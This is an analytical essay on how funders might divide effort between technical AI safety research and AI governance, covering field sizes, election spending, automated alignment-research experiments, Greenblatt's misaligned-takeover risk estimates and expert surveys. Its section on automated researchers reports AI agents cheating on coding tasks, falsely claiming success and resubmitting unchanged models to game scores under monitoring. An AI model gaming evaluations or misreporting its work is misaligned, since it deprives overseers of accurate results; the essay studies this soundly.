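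He also said that in December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Explaining this to politicians takes no new research.

Green-Lowe anticipated the objection that researchers also talk to politicians. He calculated that if 200 researchers each spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it as professionals, they would add the equivalent of ten advocates, still leaving nearly three researchers for every advocate. One reader who agreed with much of his argument thought research remained very important because nobody yet knew well enough which policies to promote. If that is right, more advocates might mainly win support for the wrong policies.

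He also had an interest in the conclusion, since his group did advocacy, most institutional donors in AI safety had refused to fund it, and he expected its staff to have to leave. This is no reason to dismiss his count, but he decided who belonged on each side, and someone else might have divided them differently. Even if the ratio is right, it describes 2025, before much of the recent political money arrived.

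### Money on the other side

Few people are paid to undo the results of alignment research, but developers can make the problem harder by building more capable systems. One commenter on McAleese's count estimated that the number of AI capabilities researchers was growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety. Governance workers also have direct opponents, and a count of people who want stricter rules omits these opponents.

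In the United States, much of the money on both sides has gone to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give the money to candidates. The largest super PAC focused on AI is Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026) later reported that the total had passed $140 million.

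Leading the Future says it supports a single national framework for AI, so it doesn't oppose all regulation, but it backs candidates who oppose separate state laws and prefer lighter regulation. Meta announced plans for another $65 million of AI-related spending on state elections, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The main group on the other side is Public First. It had raised $80 million before the November 2026 elections, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

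If Meta's plans count as opposition to stricter rules, opponents of those rules had about $205 million, more than two and a half times as much as Public First. That amounts to about $3.7 million for each US advocate in Green-Lowe's count.

It is hard to judge the value of adding to one side's effort without knowing how much the other side has spent. Economists often start by assuming that each side's chance of winning a contest equals its share of the total spending. If supporters of stricter rules have spent $80 million and opponents $140 million, supporters have a 36% chance of winning, and another $1 million would add 0.29 percentage points. If supporters had spent the same amount but opponents had spent $1 billion, another $1 million would add only 0.09 points. If opponents had spent just $1 million, it would add about 0.015 points, about a twentieth as much as in the first case, because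 supporters would be almost certain to win anyway.

Real elections don't follow this formula. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge's analysis of election filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of it for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York State Assembly. He lost, but told Sledge that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

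By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. Public First called the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. The losses may have had more to do with the parties than with AI, so they are weak evidence that the opposition's money achieves little. But they do show that a budget is not a direct measure of political influence.

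### Low and high estimates

The table gives a plausible range for each kind of effort. The high estimates of the number of people assume that the 2025 lists include only half of the people doing this work.

| Effort | Low | High | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, FTEs | 504 | 1,208 | Evaluation teams; missing company staff and academics |
| Governance, FTEs | 398 | 978 | European AI Office and broad institutes; missing academics |
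| Coefficient Giving's technical grants, 2025 | $157 million | $351 million | Whether all security and fieldbuilding grants count as technical |
| Coefficient Giving's governance grants, 2025 | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | |
| Political money for stricter AI rules, 2025–26 | $40 million | $80 million | Whether Anthropic's half counts |
| Political money for lighter AI rules, 2025–26 | $125 million | $205 million | Later donations and Meta's plans |

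Given these ranges, there could be about 0.5 to 3 technical people for each governance person. The extremes are unlikely, since a list that misses many academics in one field probably misses many in the other.

Moving the 100 evaluators from technical research to governance reverses the ranking on the original lists, but not if all 373 of Olson's company staff count as technical researchers. Technical research would then have 792 people and governance 589. The two sides would be equal if about 170 of the 373, or 46%, were doing relevant work. A funder who counts evaluation as governance should therefore still treat governance as the smaller field, unless they think most company safety work merely improves products.

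## Judge what extra effort would achieve

A funder who knows the size of each risk and how many people already work on it still has to judge what more effort would achieve. In the earlier example of the coordination problem, the larger risk was the worse target because it was harder to reduce. Another $1 million may do little about a race between two governments if neither listens to outsiders, but it may do much more about a smaller risk from a known type of flaw that better testing would catch.

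Some people who think the technical risk is very large have little hope that technical research will remove it. In comments collected in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI predicted that humans working on alignment with AI systems would probably settle on wrong answers. He thought a full shutdown of work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) had a better chance. Under the proportional rule, the high answers that MIRI employees gave to Bensinger's shortfall question are a reason to fund technical research, but Soares's comment is a reason to fund governance work.

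Views about how hard alignment is also affect which governance work looks useful. Under the forum post *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, one commenter argued that language models had turned out much easier to align than people expected in 2015. Another replied that governance deserved priority either way. The first agreed that the two views were compatible, but said the kind of governance work needed would differ. If alignment is very hard, the most useful governance work may be building ways to delay AI. If it is easy, preventing misuse and war may matter more.

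### What automated researchers achieved

Some of the best recent evidence about technical research comes from AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could find training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

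Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated the same steps:

1. It read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, and chose a method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A separate monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.
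4. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. An evaluator scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and disqualified the method if the model had become significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

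A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across the benchmarks, which is zero if a method improves the scores on all but one.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all of the longer simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues also tested.

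They also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the humans submitted one design each time and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts and probably owed something to luck. On three of the failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

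The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which human result they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues estimate that running one of the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, although the $960 excludes the cost of the chips used for training.

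An earlier experiment, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced in April, had a similar outcome on a different problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Wen and colleagues wrote that the field had far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. If they are right, extra effort could still produce useful technical research.

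### From benchmarks to more capable systems

Closing 60% of the gap on a benchmark does not remove 60% of the technical risk. Suppose a tenth of that risk comes from failures that benchmarks can already measure, and new methods remove 60% of those failures. Suppose also that half of the improvement survives in more capable systems, and that there is an 80% chance developers will use the methods. The reduction in technical risk is then

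0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.024

or 2.4%. If half of the risk came from measurable failures, it would be 12%. The experiment provides evidence about the 60% and some evidence about the survival of the improvement, but none about how much of the risk comes from measurable failures.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current language models as pretty well aligned, but its author remains very worried about future ones. Developers may eventually have to do more than train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. Researchers already knew how to detect all ten failures in the experiment.

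Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute make the best-developed objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish tasks with clear success criteria, such as writing code for an experiment, from "fuzzy" tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is good. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one is a fuzzy task, and people may be systematically bad at it. Developers also can't learn safely by trial and error, because releasing a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves could cause a catastrophe.

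Even correct papers can give false confidence when people combine them. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of being wrong about whether a new system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is about 10%. Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse when copies of the same model write the papers. They also expect training on human approval to leave the errors that human reviewers are least likely to notice.

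Some AI agents already try to cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 39 of their agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the 39 became a reported result. But the count includes only what the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

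Their most relevant evidence about future systems comes from a smaller trial. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best result scored 65% on a simulated audit, close to the released model's 72%. This time the agent was trying to raise the audit score, so the 65% isn't an independent test. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

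A small difference may not be a flaw in the trial, because the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise also relies on small steps, with each generation helping to align the next. But developers would have to repeat the step many times. If each step has a 95% chance of producing a correct safety judgement and errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are correct is about 60%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, and they expect slower research on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Bowkis and colleagues propose a list of experiments on how people could supervise fuzzy research. Their argument gives a reason to doubt one route to alignment, but it also makes research on supervision look more valuable.

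### Another dollar or another researcher

Automation can make technical research a better use of money but a worse use of a career. The $150 that pays for an hour of a researcher's time would run one of the agents for more than 37 hours. This raises a funder's return on paying for experiments of that kind, but someone who spent their career designing them would be competing with the agents.

To test whether the agents needed human ideas, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a researcher's proposal and 30 without one. The two groups performed about equally well, which suggests that the proposals added little to this kind of task. The result doesn't show that human research was useless, because all of the agents could read the existing literature, which humans had mostly written.

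If returns are logarithmic and agents did as much of some task as the roughly 600 technical researchers McAleese counted could do, total effort would double and one more person's contribution would be worth half as much. This applies only to tasks that agents can do. A person who finds a way to measure a failure that has no benchmark gives the agents something new to work on, so cheaper agents make that person's work more valuable. Chen and colleagues expect humans to choose or build the benchmarks and refine the best methods. According to Bowkis and colleagues, humans will also make most of the important judgements in the early stages of automation.

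Governance work may be harder to automate than technical research. An AI agent can draft a bill or summarise a consultation, but officials often act because they trust the person advising them or because several independent groups have told them the same thing. Advocates sometimes conclude that political agreement will become the main constraint as AI automates more research. That would make an extra advocate more valuable only if they could help bring about that agreement.

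### What governance measures changed

Supporters of a measure can see whether it passed much more easily than whether it reduced the risk. The last column of the table below lists what would still have to happen before the risk fell.

| Measure | Immediate change | What risk reduction still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law (SB 315) | A state law on auditing AI developers | Auditors find dangerous flaws, and developers act on the findings |
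| EU powers over general-purpose models | The European Commission can enforce the rules with fines | The Commission uses its powers early enough and against the right models |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies accepted commitments on internal controls and outside auditors | The companies keep to them although the law does not compel them |
| Employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | Staff took a position on the pace of AI development | Managers or politicians change what they do |

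The EU has the strongest legal powers of these four. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. These powers may change little if officials are reluctant to use them. A company could also face danger from a system it uses only internally, before offering anything to European customers.

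An audit law has a different weakness, because auditors can check only for problems they have a way to detect. If no test can reveal a model's hidden goal, the auditor will miss it just as the company did. Better evaluations would therefore make the Illinois law more valuable, and the law could get developers to act on evaluations they might otherwise ignore.

Suppose a campaign raises the chance that a state passes an audit law by 10 percentage points. If the law passes, there is a 50% chance that auditors will have the skill and access to find a dangerous flaw, and a 40% chance that the developer will then hold the system back. The law covers developers who account for half of a 10-point coordination risk. The campaign removes

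0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 points of risk

The law itself would be worth ten times as much, or 1 point, but the campaign doesn't deserve credit for all of that because the law might have passed without it. A funder who counts passed laws as successes will overlook this.

It is just as hard to know what a measure changed after it has taken effect. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September, the day before the companies signed the White House accord, so it isn't a clear example of the accord encouraging companies to be more careful. The EU's powers already applied by then and may have played some part, although OpenAI cited the alignment tests.

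The employees' letter has no legal force. It could still matter if a company fears losing staff it can't easily replace, or if legislators trust employees more than outside campaigners. To judge the letter, a funder would want an example of a decision it changed, since the number of signatures is poor evidence of its influence.

### Greenblatt's estimates by level of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, has estimated how much political will could matter. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes several levels of effort and estimates the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI under each.

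Plan A involves strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, with a takeover risk of about 7%. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for this work. Under Plan C, the leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment. Under Plan D, there is only a small team inside a company, with limited computing power and little support from management, and the risk is about 45%. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes an effort, and the risk is about 75%.

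Each of these estimates gives the risk if the world reaches a certain level of effort. They don't divide the risk between technical failure and coordination failure. The 38-point drop from 45% to 7% is the joint effect of more political will and the technical work it makes possible, so it would be a mistake to attribute 38 of the 45 points, or 84% of the risk, to coordination failure alone. Much of the benefit of Plan A comes from what researchers do with the ten years. If they made no progress in that time, the agreement would mostly postpone the danger.

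The remaining 7% can't be treated as the technical share either, because an agreement could fail if a government cheats, or if everyone complies but accepts a flawed proof of safety.

Conditional estimates can also differ for reasons other than the plan. Governments might agree to Plan A only after a frightening accident, so AI could be unusually dangerous in the worlds with an agreement, or its danger unusually easy to see. A funder who bases a decision on the estimates has to assume that moving a particular world from Plan D to Plan A would lower its risk by the full difference between the two estimates.

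Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about the best case. In the work on AI 2040, a scenario published in July 2026, he estimated about 19% for Plan A and still about 45% for Plan D. This narrows the gap from 38 points to 26.

### The chance of moving between levels

The gap in risk between two plans is the reduction a campaign would achieve if it were certain to move the world from one to the other. Plan D and Plan A are 38 points apart, so a campaign with a one in ten thousand chance of moving the world from D to A would reduce expected risk by 0.0038 points. With a one in a hundred chance, the reduction would be 0.38 points. Two funders could therefore accept all of Greenblatt's numbers and still differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the campaign's value.

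For all the plans together, the total risk is the sum of each plan's probability multiplied by its risk:

total risk = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + ...

Advocacy mainly changes the probabilities *p*, while technical research mainly changes the risks *r*. As an illustration, leave out Plans B and C, and suppose that the chances are 5% for Plan A, 70% for Plan D and 25% for Plan E. These chances are invented. With Greenblatt's 2025 estimates, the total risk is

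0.05 × 7 + 0.70 × 45 + 0.25 × 75 = 50.6%

The next table shows what three changes would be worth.

| Change | Reduction in total risk |
|---|---|
| Move 1 percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A | 0.38 points |
| Move 1 percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan D | 0.30 points |
| Lower the risk under Plan D from 45% to 44% | 0.70 points |

Lowering the risk under Plan D by one percentage point does as much good here as shifting about 1.8 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, or about 2.7 points with the newer 19% estimate for Plan A. A funder should prefer advocacy if they think it could easily achieve such a shift, and the work that helps under Plan D if they think another grant would hardly affect what two governments do.

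Moving from Plan E to Plan D is worth nearly as much as moving from D to A, and it requires far less. A company might only need to give ten people some computing power and the authority to use it. People who think of governance work only as treaties and legislation could miss this option.

### Two uses of the same numbers

In 2026, some advocates used Greenblatt's numbers to argue that political will is the bottleneck. They accept that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence reliably, but point out that companies don't even apply the measures that researchers already recommend. Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, has described a list of about 40 measures that don't seem that hard and would probably remove much of the problem. But he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite to carry out. If he is right, developing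 another safety technique may only add to the measures that companies leave undone.

Advocates add that political will helps even if alignment turns out to be very hard, because it gives researchers more time. This is a good reason to want more political will, but a funder can't use it to estimate how much $1 million would buy.

According to an AI-generated abstract of Greenblatt's 2025 post, the probabilities and risk levels instead suggest concentrating on Plans C and D and emphasise the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. This makes sense if the world is much more likely to end up with one of those plans than with Plan A. The abstract recommends focusing on increasing political will under Plan E, where there would be almost nobody inside a company to use other help.

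The two readings differ less than they seem to. Work on Plan C includes persuading a company's leaders to use their lead for safety, which is governance work even though it involves no government. Work on Plan D includes technical research that a small team could apply quickly. A funder who accepts the abstract's advice therefore still has to choose between technical safety and governance.

Greenblatt's comments from 2026 also support some of each. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he is quoted as saying that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile. He thought even a partial or lower-quality version would help, because verification and strong transparency would provide much of the benefit. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which develops the plan in detail, likewise calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction, but "plausible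 enough to aim for".

### The case that governance is less tractable

International rivalry is the most obvious obstacle to Plan A. Several critics quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubted that China would sign a deal that kept it behind the United States, or that the United States would sign one that gave up its lead. If both doubts are correct, even skilled diplomacy will not find terms that both governments accept. More advocates in Washington would not remove this obstacle, because they would not change what Beijing can accept.

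thezvi, who takes the objection seriously, replied that agreements often look impossible until circumstances change. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, few people would have predicted months of lockdowns or trillions of dollars in payments to the public. Preparation can be valuable in such a case, because a government in a crisis will probably choose from plans that already exist. A funder would have to multiply that value by the chance that a crisis comes in time, and that people recognise it as a reason to act.

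In the United States, federal opposition also makes work on state AI laws riskier. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. A law that a court overturns may achieve nothing beyond publicity. But the opposition doesn't always succeed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

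Persuasion is slow even without organised opponents. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that careful ten-minute doorstep conversations could shift attitudes slightly, by about 0.08 standard deviations. Those conversations were not about AI, and officials may respond differently from voters, but a funder should still be sceptical of a plan that relies on one meeting with a minister. Supporters of advocacy conclude that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from different people. That is a reason for more funding, but it also implies that persuading each person costs more.

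Backlash could make some of the work harmful. Ramez Naam, a critic quoted in the same collection, called the Plan A proposals "a recipe for authoritarianism", though he accepted that their intent was the opposite. If a campaign leads many people to associate AI safety with surveillance, later proposals may face more resistance. Campaigners who draw attention to how powerful AI could become, but offer no clear proposal, can also encourage somebody to start another AI company.

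If computing power keeps accumulating while governments hold back AI development under an agreement, and the agreement then collapses, developers could advance faster than they would have without it. The difference between Greenblatt's estimates for Plans A and D therefore overstates the value of an agreement that doesn't last.

Technical research is also unlikely to succeed, and some of the objections to governance depend on how hard alignment is. Maxwell Tabarrok, another critic, expected progress on alignment to continue even without a slowdown in AI development, because companies want products they can control. If he is right, neither a treaty nor much additional philanthropic research is necessary. If alignment is so hard that no realistic delay is long enough, Plan A won't work. The plan is most useful between these extremes. In the delay model used earlier for the alignment tax, if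 a solution may take up to 20 years, an agreement that holds for ten gives researchers a 50% chance of finding it before the agreement ends, and one that collapses after two gives them 10%.

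## Use surveys that ask directly where effort should go

A funder who can't tell what extra effort would achieve may want to ask people who know both fields. Respondents to a survey about the causes of AI risk describe only the danger. Respondents who are asked where more effort should go can also consider how crowded each field is and how much more it could achieve. Their answers bear more directly on the funder's decision, but each answer combines several judgements, and a funder who disagrees with one can't easily separate it from the rest.

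### The February 2026 survey of summit attendees

The most relevant recent example is a survey of attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders of work on existential risk. The organisers collected answers in February 2026 and published results for the 59 respondents who agreed to publication. The median respondent estimated a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The mean was 34%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

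The organisers also asked whether the community working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various risks and fields "on the current margin". Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps keep it permanently, had a mean score of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on it. Takeover by misaligned AI had a mean score of −0.14.

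In a separate question, respondents chose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% of respondents, or about nine people, chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth.

These answers favour governance work, whereas applying the proportional rule to Bensinger's survey favours technical research by three to one. The two results don't necessarily conflict. One summit respondent thought all the listed issues were extremely important, so they scored them mainly by how neglected they seemed. Someone who answers this way can give misaligned AI a low score and still consider it the greatest danger.

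The negative score for misaligned AI is also very small. If all 59 people answered, their scores add up to about −8, so the mean would have been zero if eight people had answered one step higher. The scores for AI-enabled human takeover add up to about +46, a much clearer result.

The score for misaligned AI was negative almost entirely because of respondents who expected AGI later. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and asked respondents by what year they saw a 50% chance of it. Respondents who named 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for preventing misaligned takeover, while those who named a later year leaned substantially towards fewer. The median year was 2033, so the average score combines two sizeable groups that disagree. A funder who expects AGI by 2030 has more reason to look at the first group's answers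 than at the average.

Even this division depends on whether the definition includes manual work. One respondent would have named a year one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs, so that narrower question could have moved someone who answered 2034 into the other group.

### Risk categories and fields of work

The question about misaligned AI takeover concerned a risk, while a different question covered technical safety research as a field of work. The −0.14 therefore doesn't show opposition to alignment research, because governance work can also reduce the risk of misaligned takeover, for example through a treaty that slows AI development. One respondent wanted a slowdown or pause to be a separate category and would have given it "much more". Without that category, this person had to decide whether support for a pause belonged under misaligned AI.

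The same is true of AI-enabled human takeover. Lawmakers could limit who controls the most capable systems, while technical researchers could look for ways to detect whether somebody has secretly trained a system to obey one person. The +0.78 is a reason to work on that danger, but a funder can't use it to choose between these projects.

Maxime Riché used the probabilities that Clarke and colleagues had published from their 2020 scenario survey to compare fields of work. Clarke objected that fields and scenarios do not match one to one. He expected some kinds of improved cooperation to make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. Riché agreed that a more precise model would help.

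The sub-field question avoids this problem because respondents chose among kinds of work. But its options were uneven. Someone who favoured governance could use all three choices on advocacy, policy and corporate advocacy, while someone who favoured technical safety research could choose it only once, so adding up the governance options would exaggerate their lead. Still, 15% is low for an option as broad as technical safety research. If everyone had chosen three sub-fields at random, each would have appeared on about 21% of the lists.

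A respondent could also want somewhat more technical research but leave it out because they thought three other fields needed money more urgently. The 15% figure is the share of respondents who put it in their top three, and many of the other 85% may not want it cut.

The organisers also did not separate money from people. According to their summary, which Claude Opus 4.6 mostly wrote and the organisers checked, attendees' memos broadly agreed that a lack of talent, not of funding, was holding the field back. If that is right, an experienced person who moves into policy may help a lot, while another $1 million for policy groups that can't find staff may achieve little. One respondent said the answer depended heavily on who was giving the money and how. They wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations, and thought most existing fellowships acted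 as internship programmes for AI companies.

### The critics and the organiser's replies

One critic called the survey an echo chamber. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the group, polled them, and presented the results as the views of AI safety leaders. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

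An organiser replied that selecting for similar views was fair for an event about existential risk. Another commenter objected that several groups care about existential risk without sharing the outlook of the summit's core. Their examples included people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, people around Anthropic, and researchers who treat safety as a social and political problem. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented.

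A broader group could have shifted the results either way. Campaigners for a pause would presumably have added votes for advocacy, and so might people at MIRI who share Nate Soares's preference for a shutdown. Academic machine learning researchers might have added votes for technical work. The selection is a good reason not to treat 15% as the whole field's view, but it isn't evidence that the true figure is higher.

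The commenter was more worried about the word "leaders". They thought that only a few people in each group shape its thinking, so the average for such a large event mixes those people's opinions with many others. They suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the summit would do moderately well. The published sample is narrower still, because it leaves out everyone who did not want their answers shared.

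The critic's complaint about the memos applies mostly to AI-enabled human takeover. The organiser agreed that the agenda and some of the most popular memos had emphasised this risk, and that some people had read them before answering. But attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and many attendees had probably thought about these questions long before. The organiser also thought many had probably answered before engaging with the memos, but did not have the full data.

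A single text barely changed experts' opinions in Field's experiment, which gives the organiser some support. But several memos from respected colleagues may be more persuasive than one text from a stranger. If the organisers recorded when people answered, they could compare scores from before and after the memos appeared.

The critic also objected that "on the current margin" was ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and asked for more of everything, while others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one risk means less for another. Two people with the same priorities could then answer differently, one giving human takeover +1 and misaligned AI 0, and the other giving them +1 and −1. If eight of the 59 respondents gave misaligned AI −1 because they assumed a fixed budget, and everyone else gave it 0, the mean would be −0.14, which is the published figure.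 The organiser's reply did not address this.

An older result has the same weakness. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of AI and machine learning researchers wanted AI safety, broadly defined, to have a higher priority than it then had. They did not have to name anything that should have a lower priority, and almost any worthwhile cause might get a majority without that requirement, so the result is of little use to a funder with a fixed budget.

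The value of additional work or funding has also changed since February 2026. Coefficient Giving planned much larger grants for the year, and Public First raised money for the November elections. Respondents who chose advocacy because it was short of money might now choose something else.

### A world without further investment

The August 2020 survey of risk scenarios asked about the effect of effort. Respondents were to imagine that people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality put no further investment or work into AI safety and governance, and that nothing else important changed. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Rationality here refers to a community that is interested in clear reasoning and has long worried about AI.

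The survey's mean probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 32% for that world and 23% for the actual world. The medians were 25% and 10%.

The means differ by 9 percentage points and the medians by 15. If the same people answered both questions, they thought the future work would reduce the risk by 9 points on average. The difference in medians can't be interpreted this way, because the two median answers may have come from different people.

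The 9 points are the value of all the work these people would do from 2020 onwards, so they can't be used as the value of one more grant. Suppose the community had already done 1,000 person-years of work, and another 9,000 would remove 9 points of risk. That is an average of 0.001 points per person-year. But if returns are logarithmic, one more person-year after those would remove only about 0.0004 points, because people would already be doing the most useful work.

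The question also pools technical research and governance work, so all 9 points could come from alignment research, from advocacy, or from a combination in which neither would have achieved much alone. Respondents had to decide who counted as aligned with these ideas, which isn't obvious for a safety researcher at a large company. Many were estimating the value of their own community's work, which they had reason to rate highly.

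Even so, the organisers compared two levels of effort directly, so readers can interpret the answers without dividing the risk between causes. The comparison would be more useful to a funder if it involved a smaller change in effort and covered technical safety and governance separately.

### Surveys that rate options

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical AI safety and security research on a scale from 1 to 5. Tractability meant how much progress an additional $10 million would bring.

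The most promising areas involved early warning and monitoring. According to *Expert Survey*'s conference abstract, they included tests for specific dangerous capabilities (such as deception, cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons), research on how new abilities emerge as systems grow, and better oversight of AI agents.

Separate ratings for importance and tractability are more useful to a funder than a single rating. If experts rate an area as important but doubt that $10 million would help, the funder can leave it to governments or larger donors. A funder who disagrees with the experts about importance may still find their tractability rating useful.

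But this kind of tractability differs from the one in the formula for marginal value, which is the progress from a given percentage increase in effort. Another $10 million is a 10% increase for an area that already receives $100 million, but a 1,000% increase for one that receives $1 million. The experts' ratings therefore already include neglectedness, and a funder who multiplied them by a separate neglectedness score would count it twice. The funder also can't treat the ratings as quantities, since an area rated 4 isn't necessarily twice as tractable as one rated 2.

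All 105 areas are technical, so the results can't show whether the next $10 million should go to governance instead. But the areas include tests for dangerous capabilities, which some funders would count as governance work.

*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by the AI security company Irregular, shows how much a ranking can depend on the question. It lists the ten most important priorities and, separately, the ten most cost-effective. The cost-effective ones are mostly basic resources that many organisations could share, such as assessment protocols and incident response practices. The most important ones tend to require government partnerships or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out. A small funder who used the list of important priorities might spend everything on a project that cannot succeed without a government partner.

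### A questionnaire with four risk estimates

A better survey for dividing effort between technical safety research and governance work would ask each person for four estimates of the same risk. The answers in the table are invented.

| Level of effort | Risk of existential catastrophe from AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Effort continues as now expected | 30% | |
| 50% more technical safety research | 28% | 2 points |
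| 50% more governance work | 27% | 3 points |
| 50% more of both | 24% | 6 points |

This respondent thinks that extra technical research alone would remove 2 points of risk and extra governance work alone would remove 3. Together they would remove 6, which is 1 more than the sum:

interaction = 6 − 2 − 3 = 1 point

For example, the extra point might come from rules that give researchers time to finish better tests. If the interaction were negative, the two kinds of work would partly replace each other.

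Respondents don't have to say how much of the 30% is technical, so someone who thinks every catastrophe would have both technical and governance causes can answer as easily as someone who thinks the causes are separate.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, forecasters estimated many of the risks under specified scenarios for AI progress. The institute used the differences between these estimates to identify part of the additional risk from rapid progress. The questionnaire proposed here would ask similar conditional questions, but would vary the amount of safety and governance work instead of AI progress.

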